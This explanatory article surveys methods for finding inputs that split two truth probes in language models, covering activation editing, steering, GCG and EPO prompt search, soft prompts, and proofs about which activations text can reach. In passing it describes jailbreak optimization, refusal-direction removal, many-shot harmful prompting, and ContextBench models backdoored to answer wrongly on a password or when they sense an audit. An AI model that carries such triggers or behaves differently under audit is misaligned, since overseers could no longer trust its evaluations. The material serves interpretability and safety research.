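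A more general difficulty is that small edits have little effect on later layers. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) edited activations at layer 2 and found that activations near the last layer barely changed until the edits were large enough, then changed sharply. Researchers call the range where edits have little effect an *activation plateau*. In GPT-2 small, Giglemiani and colleagues moved activations at layer 1 towards those of another text, and the final layer changed fastest at a distance of about 21 on average. The edits of 4 and 6.67 in the table are much smaller.

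An optimized edit might leave the plateau sooner, because sensitivity depends strongly on direction. By one measure, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found the most responsive directions up to 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. MELBO, an existing method they describe, searches for directions that change a later layer as much as possible. This resembles a search for splits, except that it rewards any large change rather than a disagreement between probes. On a plateau, the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide to what happens further out, so it makes sense to try several starting points and size limits.

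A split found this way can reflect how the model works, but part of it may come directly from the edit. The residual stream carries the edit δ forward to the probes, which alone changes the gap between their scores by (w_A − w_B)·δ. Subtracting this from the total change in the gap leaves the part caused by the layers' response to the edit. The larger this remainder, the more the model's own processing pushed the two scores apart.

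A failed search is harder to interpret. The later layers may keep the two scores together, or the search may have got stuck.

### Steering

Projected gradient ascent finds a new edit for each text. Steering is the special case in which we choose one vector v in advance and add it to the activations at every token position, whatever the text:

h → h + λv

λ sets the steering strength, and v is usually the difference between two class means, v = μ₊ − μ₋. For truth, μ₊ is the average activation on true statements and μ₋ the average on false ones. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) define steering this way in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, and leave open how close a steered activation comes to one that some prompt produces. When they steered small models towards an "evil" persona, λ = 1 worked for two of them, but λ = 2 made those two produce garbage text.

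*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) scales v to length 1 and adds it at every position of layer 40, while *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) adds its vector only at positions after the prompt.

Steering with a truth vector v is a poor way to split rival probes. For any probe with weights w, w·v is its average score on the true statements minus its average score on the false ones. If both probes classify those statements correctly, this difference is positive for both, so steering moves their scores in the same direction. The probes can disagree only while one score has crossed zero and the other hasn't.

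With the three-number probes, the labelled activations are (2, −1, 0.5) for true and (−1, 1, 0.5) for false, so their difference is v = (3, −2, 0). If we add λv to the false activation, A's score is −1.2 + 1.8λ and B's is −1 + 2λ. The probes disagree only when λ is between 0.5 and 0.67. We could instead steer along w_A − w_B, or along the difference between two groups of texts on which we expect the probes to disagree, but choosing those groups requires guessing in advance how the probes differ.

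Steering is more useful for testing whether a direction affects what the model says. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) asked Llama 2 13B to label statements about Spanish words as true or false. They took a truth direction from each of two probes, both fitted to statements about cities and the negations of those statements, and added it to the activations at the end of each false statement. They scaled each direction so that adding it raised the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The difference of means direction scored 0.85 and the logistic regression direction scored 0.33, although the two probes classified the statements about equally well.

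Marks and Tegmark's proposed explanation is that when another feature varies in the data and its direction overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel that feature out. The tilted weights are good for reading truth but point away from the direction in which true and false statements differ. This also counts against the formula for the best edit, which moves activations along probe weights. In the larger Llama 2 70B, the two methods were closer, at 0.81 and 0.61.

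A strong effect doesn't prove that a direction represents truth, either. Marks and Tegmark also built a direction from likely and unlikely endings to text that had nothing to do with facts. It scored 0.70 in the 13B model, although probes trained on the same text were poor at classifying truth overall. The direction may have worked because likelihood and truth are strongly correlated in the Spanish statements.

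Ying and colleagues found that adding a direction that separated true from false across all their datasets made the model's answers slightly worse, while adding directions specific to one dataset raised its confidence in correct answers. If steering along one probe's direction changes the output more than steering along the other's, we learn which direction influences the model more, but not which probe tracks truth.

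## How does a search over input text split two probes?

A search over input text finds only splits at activations that some text can produce, but it is harder than editing activations because we can't change a token by a small amount.

The basic method comes from vision science, where researchers needed a way to compare models that agreed on nearly all the usual test images.

### Inputs on which two models disagree

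Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, compared nine models that recognize handwritten digits to find out which classifies images most like a person does. They built *controversial stimuli*, images that one model classifies as, say, a 7 and another as a 3. Each search started from random noise and changed the image by gradient ascent. In its simplest form, the search increased the smaller of model A's probability that the image contains a 7 and model B's probability that it contains a 3, since the smaller one is high only if both are.

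The search can run without anyone knowing the right answer, because if two models give incompatible answers, at least one of them is wrong. By comparison, someone who alters an image of a 3 to fool a single classifier has to assume that it still shows a 3, and a large alteration may have turned it into a 7. People supply the trusted labels after the search has found controversial images, which are images that the models classify differently. Golan and colleagues showed 30 people 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. The model that best predicted the participants' judgements classifies an image by estimating how likely each digit would be to produce it.

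The search can fail. If both models assign exactly the same images to each digit, no controversial image exists. Golan and colleagues accepted only images with a score of at least 0.75, and some of their searches never reached that score.

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to text in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*. They compared nine language models, ranging from one that only counts pairs of neighbouring words to GPT-2. They showed 100 English speakers pairs of eight-word sentences and asked which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to come across. On random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models mostly rated the same sentence as more likely, and they didn't differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices.

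To make the models disagree, the researchers replaced words in a natural sentence to lower its probability under one model without lowering it under the other. This resembles the activation edit that lowers B's score while holding A's fixed. For example, "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" became "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which is less likely than the original under GPT-2 but not under another model, ELECTRA. Swapping the models' roles turned the same sentence into "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling". The models rank the two new sentences in opposite orders.

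On pairs like this, GPT-2, ELECTRA and RoBERTa predicted people's choices significantly better than the other six models, and the three weakest models scored far below 50%. A model can do worse than guessing because each human choice agrees with exactly one of the two models being compared. Similarly, if two truth probes split on a statement with a trusted label, exactly one of them would match the label.

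### Swapping one token at a time

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10^56 possible prompts of 12 tokens, so we can't try them all. Ordinary gradient ascent doesn't work either. Before the first layer, the model looks up a fixed vector for each token, called its *embedding*. The gradient gives a direction to nudge the embedding of "Paris", but the nudged vector isn't the embedding of any token.

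Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method published in 2023 for finding text that makes chat models comply with harmful requests, uses the gradient only to guess which swaps are worth trying. Let g be the gradient of the quantity we want to increase, taken with respect to the embedding at one position. If we replace token a there with token b, the estimated change is

(e_b − e_a)·g

where e_a and e_b are the two tokens' embeddings. With e_a = (1, 0), e_b = (0, 1) and g = (0.5, 2), the estimate is 1.5. One backward pass through the model gives g at every position, and therefore an estimate for every possible single swap. The estimates can be badly off, because they assume that the quantity changes in a straight line all the way from one token to the other. GCG therefore runs the model on a sample of the promising swaps and keeps the one that actually does best.

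The prompts that GCG finds are usually gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, extended it into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which also penalizes improbable text. They used it to find prompts that strongly activate a chosen part of a model. To apply it to two truth probes, we could maximize

L(t) = z_A(t) − z_B(t) − λH(t)

Here z_A(t) and z_B(t) are the probes' scores at the last token of text t, with both weight vectors scaled to length 1. H(t) is the text's average cross-entropy:

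H(t) = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where n is the number of tokens and p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. Predictable text has a low H. For 12-token pieces of ordinary text, Thompson and colleagues measured an average of 3.7, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2.5% per token, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

The number λ sets the strength of this fluency penalty. Suppose one prompt has a gap of 6 between the probes' scores and a cross-entropy of 8, and another has a gap of 3 and a cross-entropy of 4. With λ = 1 their totals are −2 and −1, so the more fluent prompt wins. With λ = 0.1 they are 5.2 and 2.6, and the other prompt wins. The best value is hard to guess in advance, so EPO uses several at once. With the settings from 2024, it works as follows:

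1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens, and choose eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each prompt, compute the objective and its gradient, and list the 512 most promising replacement tokens at each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, each with one token replaced by a token from the lists.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies. For each value of λ, keep the copy with the highest total.
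5. Repeat from step 2, for 300 rounds in all. Every 30 rounds, discard all the prompts but one, so that the search can move away from a dead end.

The result is a set of prompts that range from fluent ones with a small gap to garbled ones with a large gap.

As with activation edits, a large gap between the two probes' scores doesn't always mean the probes split, so it's safer to replace z_A − z_B with the smaller of z_A and −z_B. Golan and colleagues' score for images takes the smaller of two values for the same reason.

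One advantage of the simple difference is that it connects the problem to a published test. When two linear probes read the same layer, z_A − z_B depends only on how far the activation lies along the direction w_A − w_B. Thompson and colleagues used EPO to search for prompts whose activations lie far along random directions, with 50 directions at each of seven layers of Pythia 12B. EPO's prompts lay further along these directions than the best matches from a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text. But the scan did slightly better when they counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 (about two standard deviations above the average).

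This suggests running both probes over a large collection of text before optimizing anything. One pass can serve any number of probe pairs and finds only natural text. The result may not fully apply to w_A − w_B, though, which isn't a random direction. Rival probes agree on the labelled data, so their scores may rise and fall together on most ordinary text, and splits would then be rare in any collection. EPO also moved the activations least in the middle layers, where the truth probes of Poulis and colleagues first handled negation well.

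### What a failed search means

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron in Pythia 12B, changing only the random starting prompts. The neuron responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". The highest activation found in each run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it varied from 0 to 8.6. Someone who had seen only the run with the lowest result would have concluded that the neuron's activation can't exceed 2.4.

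The search changes one token at a time and gets stuck when no single change helps. For example, an important word may consist of two tokens, and replacing either one alone makes the text worse, even if replacing both would make it better. Each run took about 200 seconds on a single graphics processor, so 60 runs took a little over three hours, which makes repeating a search practical. But even 60 failures wouldn't prove that no suitable prompt exists.

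The best evidence for this comes from searches where researchers already knew that a suitable prompt existed. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) contains 715 tasks for testing such methods. Some use models that the researchers trained to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contains a password. EPO and GCG searched for text that makes the wrong answers more likely. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts, and GCG did so in 2.5%. Neither recovered a password of two or three tokens. Part of a password has no effect on the answers, so the search gets no signal that it is getting closer.

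A split could be hidden in the same way if it depends on two words that matter only together. But a search for a split would probably get more guidance than this, because a probe's score can rise a little before it changes sign. Another ContextBench model answers wrongly when the prompt contains signs that someone is auditing it. When EPO targeted the model's output, it never found text like the real trigger. Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe to detect the trigger and had EPO search along the probe's direction instead. The resulting prompts produced wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. Training that probe required examples of the trigger, so this method wouldn't help find an unknown trigger. But the result shows that EPO can work well when it targets a suitable direction in activation space. A pair of truth probes provides a direction without any examples of the split.

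Newer methods are less prone to getting stuck, mostly because they make larger or better-informed changes. Graham and colleagues extended EPO in two ways. In one, GPT-4o rewrites the current prompts every 50 rounds. In the other, a model that can fill gaps in a text periodically replaces the tokens that contribute least. Many of the tests use *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction, called a *latent*, ideally corresponds to one concept. The gap-filling version got a higher activation than plain EPO on 60% of the latents and a lower one on 37%, a modest gain.

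*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) first builds prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the prompts in three separate groups so that one early high-scoring prompt doesn't displace the rest. It then alternates between token swaps chosen using the gradient and swaps chosen using the model's predictions. On 486 latents in Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of them, EPO on 78.6%, and BEAST, a gradient-free method, on 84.0%.

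In the same comparison, GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of the latents, whereas in ContextBench EPO beat GCG on 92.4%. ContextBench accepted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, which excludes most of GCG's output. Cardoso and colleagues compared activations whatever the text looked like, and they gave GCG six independent prompts. So the better method depends on whether the prompt has to be readable.

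Cardoso and colleagues also investigated why GCG is unreliable. The swaps that raised the activation were spread almost evenly over the gradient's ranking of candidates, although the top of the ranking contained more of the largest gains. The results also depended on chance, since the final activations of repeated runs from the same starting prompt typically differed by 20% of the highest activation known from ordinary text. Starting from model-written text gave better results than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases.

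### Asking for two things at once

None of these studies looked for text that splits truth probes. The closest published experiments try to activate two latents at the same token. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, tried this in GPT-2 with one latent that responds to legalization and another that responds to Wonder Woman. They couldn't activate both at one token with prompts written by hand. In a sentence that ended in "Wonder-weed", one latent responded to "Wonder-" and the other to "weed". Evolutionary prompt optimization found a prompt that activated both at the same token, but only with a very small fluency penalty, and neither latent reached its maximum.

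They also had to decide how to combine two activations a and b into one number. With a simple sum, the search can raise one and neglect the other. After trying several alternatives, including the smaller of the two, they settled on a formula that rewards balance, apart from some adjustments for negative values:

(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

If a and b are both 5, the result is 5,120. If they are 9 and 1, it's about 3,260, and if they are 10 and 0, it's only 10. All three pairs sum to 10.

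Cardoso and colleagues used the same formula in a brief experiment with ADAPT. ADAPT found a prompt containing "Stark magnet" for a pair of latents, one that responds to Marvel films and one that responds to magnets (Stark is Iron Man's surname). They report that other pairs can't be combined. If each latent responds only to a narrow set of words, there may be no single token that activates both.

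To search for a split, we would set a to A's score and b to minus B's score. The search would then have to raise one score while lowering the other, whereas the published experiments raise both. The difficulty presumably depends on how strongly the two scores are correlated. Unrelated latents can vary independently, but if two probes' scores have a correlation of 0.99 on ordinary text, raising one while lowering the other may be like trying to activate two mutually exclusive latents at once. If the search failed, we couldn't tell from that alone whether no split exists or the search missed one.

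### Searching between the tokens

The search is easier if the input doesn't have to consist of real tokens. In *embedding-space optimization*, we feed the model a sequence of vectors in place of token embeddings and adjust every number in them by gradient ascent. The result is called a *soft prompt*. This method falls between searching activation space and searching input text. The model computes all the activations, as it does for text, but no user could type the input, so the activations may not be reachable from real text.

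*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) gives an idea of how much easier this is. It searched for prompt endings that would make the model's activations match those produced by steering it towards German. When the ending was 20 freely adjustable vectors, Gemma 2 2B answered in German on 29 of 30 prompts and Qwen3 1.7B on 28. Endings made of 20 real tokens did much worse, and the paper concludes that the search over tokens is a limitation. The search may have missed good endings, or none of that length may exist. These results don't show whether any text could reproduce a steered activation exactly.

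Rounding a soft prompt to text, by replacing each vector with the nearest token, often destroys its effect. Thompson and colleagues give this as a reason to search over tokens directly, and cite *What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020), an early attempt to find inputs that activate parts of a text model. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) measured what rounding does to an embedding optimized to attack reasoning models. The nearest token sequence was often farther away than the attack could tolerate, and the attack consistently failed after rounding. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) notes that gradient descent on embeddings can end at an optimum that corresponds to no tokens.

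Even when the rounded text looks meaningful, it may have nothing to do with what the soft prompt does. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts for five classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They added a term to the training objective that pulled each prompt towards an unrelated text. Averaged over 62 such texts, the prompts for four of the tasks rounded almost perfectly to the text they had been pulled towards, with a relative drop in accuracy of about 2% or less. Prompts for the fifth task matched their texts slightly less well and had a slightly larger drop in accuracy. One prompt for rating film reviews rounded to a line of program code. The drop was smaller in larger models, at 0.2% in the largest version of GPT-2 and 1.2% in the smallest.

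A soft prompt can split two truth probes even when the text it rounds to does not. Rounding divides the space of embeddings into regions, one for each token. Every point in the region around "France" rounds to "France", but a deep network can respond very differently to different points in it. Suppose a soft prompt splits the probes and rounds to "Paris is in France". We have to run the model on the real sentence to learn whether the probes disagree about it. If they agree, the readable text doesn't explain the split.

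Soft prompts may be more useful as a check on a failed token search. If a soft prompt of the same length easily splits the probes, the layers below the probes can separate the two scores, so the search failed because of the restriction to tokens or the search method. If the soft prompt also fails, there is somewhat more reason to think the scores stay together in this model.

### Text that makes no claim

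A text made of real tokens can still be meaningless. In the digit experiments, many of the images that split two standard classifiers looked like meaningless patterns to people, who agreed with neither model. Adding images without digits to one classifier's training data didn't stop this. The optimized sentences could also be odd. GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" than to "You can reach his stories on an instant", but all ten people who saw the pair chose the second sentence.

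Those oddities still counted as evidence because the questions had answers. We can say whether any image contains a 7, and which of any two strings of words we would be more likely to come across. But only a statement can be true or false, and a garbled string isn't a statement. If one probe labels it "true" and the other "false", the disagreement doesn't help us choose between them, because there is no right answer. At most, it shows that a strong score from either probe can come from something other than truth.

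Garbled prompts also produce unusual activations. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used GCG to find garbled prompts that have nearly the same effect on a model's output as ordinary ones. Across many models, simple classifiers could distinguish the two kinds of prompt by their last-token activations, even with only a few of the values. Text input can produce these activations, but they differ recognizably from those that ordinary prompts produce. Two probes that disagree only on such activations might never disagree in normal use.

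The garbled prompts relied on rare tokens, and the most influential token was often a punctuation mark at the end. Truth probes usually read the last token, so a search that is free to choose it might split the probes with an odd punctuation mark and leave the rest of the text almost irrelevant. Fixing the last token as a full stop would prevent this.

A fluency penalty helps reduce the worst of the gibberish. Graham and colleagues asked people to rate the fluency of some of their examples, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with cross-entropy. Starting the search from ordinary language also helps. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, used EPO to find short prompts that move a model's activations away from a sycophancy direction. One search began with "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully"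 and ended with "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions". With the new prompt, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 71% to 52%, close to the 50% that would mean no bias. But most of the strongest prompts they found were incoherent, because there is a trade-off between fluency and effect.

Cardoso and colleagues tested the penalty separately by adding it to GCG. Larger values of λ gave lower activations. Three raters also judged how clearly each prompt showed what its latent responds to, and a penalty with λ = 1 made no significant difference to their ratings. Prompts with higher activations tended to be rated clearer, which suggests that a better search matters more than a stronger penalty. That might not hold for truth probes. A latent ideally represents one concept, so a prompt that activates it strongly tends to display that concept, but the difference between two probes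 may not correspond to any concept.

Low cross-entropy means that each token is likely given the ones before it, and text can have it without stating anything. One of the fluent prompts Thompson and colleagues found was "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or". Its cross-entropy is about 4.5, which makes it as predictable as much ordinary text, but it breaks off before the sentence ends. Repeating a single word can produce very low values. The penalty also favours generic text, and as Shabalin and colleagues point out, maximizing fluency isn't the same as sampling the text a model would normally write. The number of splits a search finds is therefore weak evidence of how common they are in ordinary text.

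The search can also meet its goal through superficial features of the wording. In one ContextBench task, the goal was to edit a story so that a healthcare plan would turn out to be "rash" and not "sound". EPO inserted the words "shingles", "fever" and "headache", which make "rash" likely in the sense of a skin condition. In the sycophancy data, the sycophantic answer often had the label A, and some of the prompts Saini and colleagues found simply contained the letter B. A search for text that splits two probes could produce similar tricks.

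Restricting what the search may change is a better way to get a text we can label. In their search, Saini and colleagues added each candidate prompt to questions from the training data and measured the activation after the whole text. We could likewise end each text with a fixed claim, such as "Paris is in France.", and search only over the words before it. We would then have a trusted label for each split, unless the added words change the claim, as "It is false that" would. In the ContextBench stories, EPO often reversed what a sentence implied by adding a conjunction, so a person would still need to read each result to check for such changes.

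A stricter option is to let the search vary only the names in a template such as "The city of X is in Y". We can then check every candidate statement in an atlas, but the search can find only disagreements between the probes on statements that fit the template.

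## Can any input produce an activation found by direct editing?

Almost certainly, no input produces exactly the same activation as a direct edit. A model turns each prompt into one point in activation space, and an edit chosen by formula or gradient will practically never land on one of those points. But a probe gives nearly the same score to any two activations that are close together, so for finding where probes diverge, it matters more whether some text produces an activation near the edited one. There is much less evidence about that.

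### The states that text can reach

Pick a layer of the model, and let h(s) be the activation at the last token of a token sequence s. The *reachable set* is

R = {h(s) : s is a sequence of at most K tokens}

where K is the longest input the model accepts. This covers earlier positions too. In a model that reads from left to right, the activation at the fifth token depends only on the first five tokens, so it is the last-token activation of a shorter sequence. The user of a chat model can reach only part of R, because the developer's formatting tokens surround whatever the user types.

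The idea comes from control theory, which studies the states that an operator can bring a system into. *GenCtrl* (2026) notes that a reachable set is countable when prompts consist of discrete tokens, so its members could be listed one by one. If prompt length is also limited, the set is finite. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^(5.1n) sequences of n tokens. Activation space is continuous, so nearly all of its points lie outside R.

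These gaps exist because the input is made of tokens. The layers themselves leave none, as Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved. If we may feed a GPT-style model any vectors we like in place of token embeddings, it can produce every possible activation. Each half of a layer computes x + f(LN(x)), where LN is a normalization step that keeps the length of its output below a fixed limit. The update f(LN(x)) therefore can't be longer than some number M. To produce a target y, we need an x that satisfies

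x = y − f(LN(x))

The right-hand side always lies within M of y, so it maps the ball of radius M around y into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself has at least one fixed point, which is the x we need. So every split found by editing activations can also be produced by some soft prompt. Jiang and Haghtalab note that their result doesn't extend to real tokens.

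### Each prompt has its own activation

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the map from prompts to last-token activations is almost surely *injective*, meaning that different prompts give different activations. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the model's random initial weights.

Take two different prompts s and s′, let θ stand for all the model's weights, and define

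g(θ) = ‖h(s; θ) − h(s′; θ)‖²

This is zero exactly when the two prompts collide. The proof relies on g being *real-analytic*, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. A real-analytic function can be zero at isolated points, as sine is, but it can't be zero throughout a region unless it's zero everywhere. The function max(0, x) is zero for every negative x but not for positive x, so it isn't real-analytic, and the proof doesn't cover models that use it.

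We therefore need to find only one setting of the weights at which g isn't zero. If the prompts end in different tokens, we can switch off all the layers, so that each activation is just the embedding of the last token plus a vector for its position. If the prompts differ earlier, we can set one attention head to copy information from the first difference to the end. Since g isn't zero everywhere, its zeros form a set of *measure zero*, which takes up no volume, just as a curve takes up no area in a plane. Random weights land in such a set with probability 0, and Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a finite number of ordinary training steps can't push them into it. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the result holds for all of them at once.

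Among 100,000 texts, which form about 5 billion pairs, no two produced the same activations in any model tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between any two texts' activations was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last.

The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. With 16 bits for each of 4,096 numbers, a computer can store at most 2^65,536 different activations, or about 10^19,728. There are more possible prompts than that once the length passes about 3,900 tokens, so some long prompts must produce the same activation. Coarser rounding causes these collisions much sooner. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, Von Strauss (2025) rounded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found no collisions at 8 bits per number, but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits.

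Nikolaou and colleagues turned injectivity into an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its activations. It needs the activation at every token position of one layer, and works as follows:

1. Run the model on candidate first tokens until one of them gives the recorded activation at position 1.
2. Keep that token, append candidates for the second token, and stop when the activation at position 2 matches.
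3. Continue in the same way to the end of the prompt.

Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the prompt is "ab". SIPIT finds "a" in at most three trials and then "b" in at most three more. For 20 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, it needs at most a million trials, although there are about 10^94 possible prompts. It also uses gradients to try promising tokens first. On GPT-2 small, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average, while trying tokens in random order took over an hour. SIPIT still picks the right token if the recorded activation is off by less than half the distance between the two closest candidates' activations.

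Recovering a prompt from the last activation alone is much harder, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave it to future work. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained a separate network to reconstruct 512-token texts from a single last-token activation. The network got 5.0% of the tokens right using activations from a transformer trained to predict the next token, compared with 4.7% using activations from an untrained transformer. An activation-space search often returns just one edited vector. Even if some prompt produced that vector exactly, and the vector contained all the information needed to identify the prompt, we might have no practical way to find it.

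### Why steering misses the reachable set

Mishra and colleagues used the same kind of proof to show that steered activations are almost surely unreachable. Let r̃ be the activation at position i of a prompt s when we steer with a vector v, and let r′ be the unedited activation at position k of another prompt s′. A match between them means that

g = ‖r′ − r̃‖²

is zero. This g is again real-analytic, so one setting at which it isn't zero is enough to show that matches have probability 0.

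For a random vector v, the setting is easy to find. If v = 0, there is no steering, and g is the same function as in the injectivity proof, which isn't zero everywhere. We would also expect this result from the geometry, because the reachable states are separate points, and shifting one by a random amount has zero probability of landing exactly on another.

Real steering vectors are computed from the model's own activations rather than drawn at random. Adding a difference-of-means vector to one prompt's activation could therefore, in principle, give exactly another prompt's activation. This does happen when each class contains only one prompt. For the classes {"Paris is in France"} and {"Paris is in Australia"}, the vector is the first prompt's last-token activation minus the second's, so adding it to the second gives the first. Mishra and colleagues therefore require at least two prompts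 in each class. They also assume that the prompts vary in length and that the prompts in a class never all share the same token at the same position. Under these conditions, they construct witnesses and conclude that steering with such a vector almost surely never matches any prompt's activation.

They say that these assumptions hold for all practical sets of prompts, but truth datasets often violate the assumption about shared tokens. Every statement of the form "The city of X is in Y" begins with the same three words. In the contrast pairs used by CCS, every text in one class ends in "Yes" and every text in the other ends in "No". The published proof doesn't cover these datasets, though its conclusion probably still holds for them because a different witness could complete the proof.

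Mishra and colleagues also considered a vector chosen to produce a match, which we can always make by subtracting the activation we have from the activation we want. They proved that if the match holds at one position, it almost surely fails at the next, because the same vector would have to equal a second, unrelated difference. Suppose activations were single numbers, 2 and 5 at successive positions in our prompt and 3 and 9 in the prompt we want to imitate. Adding 1 gives a match at the first position but gives 6 instead of 9 at the next, even if we ignore how the first edit affects later tokens. This restriction doesn't apply to a search that chooses a new edit for each position.

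### Trying to find the prompts anyway

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small chat models: Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They steered the models either by removing a direction associated with refusing harmful requests or by adding an "evil" persona vector, and used ten prompts for each method.

They first ran SIPIT on unedited activations, and it recovered the original prompts. Because running prompts in batches introduces small numerical differences, they counted a token as a match if its activation was roughly ten times closer to the target activation than the next best candidate's. SIPIT failed at the first token on steered activations, for every model and prompt.

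They then forced it to continue by choosing the closest token at each position, even when none matched. Even with strong steering, this usually recovered the original prompt exactly, and otherwise produced nearly the same text. When they ran the models on the recovered prompts without steering, the models gave ordinary answers.

Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign that steering causes shifts that no other prompt can reproduce. Simple geometry could also explain it. Suppose another token's activation is 3 away from the original token's, and the steering vector has length 10 and is perpendicular to the difference between them. The steered activation is then 10 away from the original token's activation and √(10² + 3²) ≈ 10.4 away from the other's. The original remains closer however long the steering vector is. So we would expect the same result from any direction that has little to do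 with which token is present. If edits that make truth probes disagree behave similarly, the closest text will usually be the statement we started from, on which the probes agree.

SIPIT considers only prompts of the same length as the original, so the researchers also tried longer ones. Before the test request, they put up to 64 examples, each a harmful request with a compliant answer. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama often complied, much as it did under steering, but its activations on the request and the answer were farther from the steered ones than with no examples. The distance didn't shrink in the other two models either. A prompt can therefore produce similar behaviour through different activations. The increase in distance is weaker evidence about steering, since any long prefix changes later activations.

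None of their other attempts succeeded either:

- They used GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to improve the result, to make Llama 3.1 8B give a steered answer. In the example they show, the final prompt spelled out how the answer should begin, and the model still refused.
- They told Llama 3.2 1B to copy a steered answer that they had put in the prompt. It copied the answer word for word, but its activations still differed from the steered ones. Injectivity predicts this, because the text before the answer was different.
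- They trained soft prompts of 1 to 15 vectors and placed them before the request. These didn't reproduce the steered answers, and neither did the nearest real tokens.

The soft prompts' failure doesn't conflict with Jiang and Haghtalab's result, which applies when we can choose every input vector. In the soft-prompt test, the request's tokens stayed fixed, and the training may also have missed a good solution. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that searches like these can't prove that no prompt would work. They also acknowledge that their theorems don't cover models with rounded numbers, though they got similar results in a version of the Llama model with 4-bit numbers.

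### Exact equality is a demanding standard

Almost every edit, however small, produces an unreachable activation. Only finitely many activations are reachable, so a straight line from any activation meets only finitely many of them. An edit of length 1.5 along that line will almost surely miss them all, and so will one of length 0.000001. Even the midpoint between the activations for "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy" is almost surely unreachable. The theorems therefore don't distinguish an activation unlike anything text produces from one that differs from a natural state only in the ninth decimal place.

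SIPIT's failure at the first token is also less informative than it seems. The activation at position 1 depends only on the first token, so it can take no more values than there are tokens in the vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama. These are so few points in a space of thousands of dimensions that we should expect a steered activation to be far from all of them. The activation at the 500th token of a longer prompt might be much closer, but SIPIT compares activations only at the same position.

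The proof that a match fails at the next token matters if we want a prompt to reproduce a whole steered answer. But a truth probe usually reads a single activation, so a prompt would only need to match that one.

A text doesn't have to produce the edited activation exactly to make the probes disagree, either. If both weight vectors have length 1 and an edited activation gets +2 from probe A and −2 from probe B, the probes also disagree on any activation less than 2 away from it. In the earlier GPT-2 small example, a distance of 2 is 5% of the average distance between two natural states. If the search requires scores further from zero, a text's activation can be further from the edited one and the probes will still disagree on it.

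Even this is stricter than necessary. Two linear probes disagree throughout an unbounded wedge of activation space, so they disagree on any text whose activation lands in that wedge, however far it is from the edited activation. Showing that no text produces an activation near the edited one therefore doesn't show that the probes agree on every text.

The same distinction applies to a model's output. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) found that, more than 97% of the time, adding a prompt of at most 10 tokens to a Wikipedia passage could make a model predict the correct next token. Thousands of different activations can lead to the same next token, so a chosen output is much easier to reach than a chosen activation. A split is more like an output, because many activations can produce it. But we can't assume that every output is easy to reach, since *GenCtrl* found that current models are seldom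 fully controllable even on simple tasks.

### How close do edited activations come?

The most direct measurements come from Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, who compared steering with instructions meant to have the same effect. They gave a model an instruction to show some trait, such as sycophancy, and recorded its activations on the response. They then removed the instruction, steered the model instead, and recorded its activations on the same response. If p is the change caused by the instruction and e is the change caused by steering, the relative error is

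‖p − e‖ / ‖p‖

The error is 0 when the imitation is perfect and 1 when there is no steering. For example, if p = (3, 4) and e = (3, 0), the error is 4/5 = 0.8.

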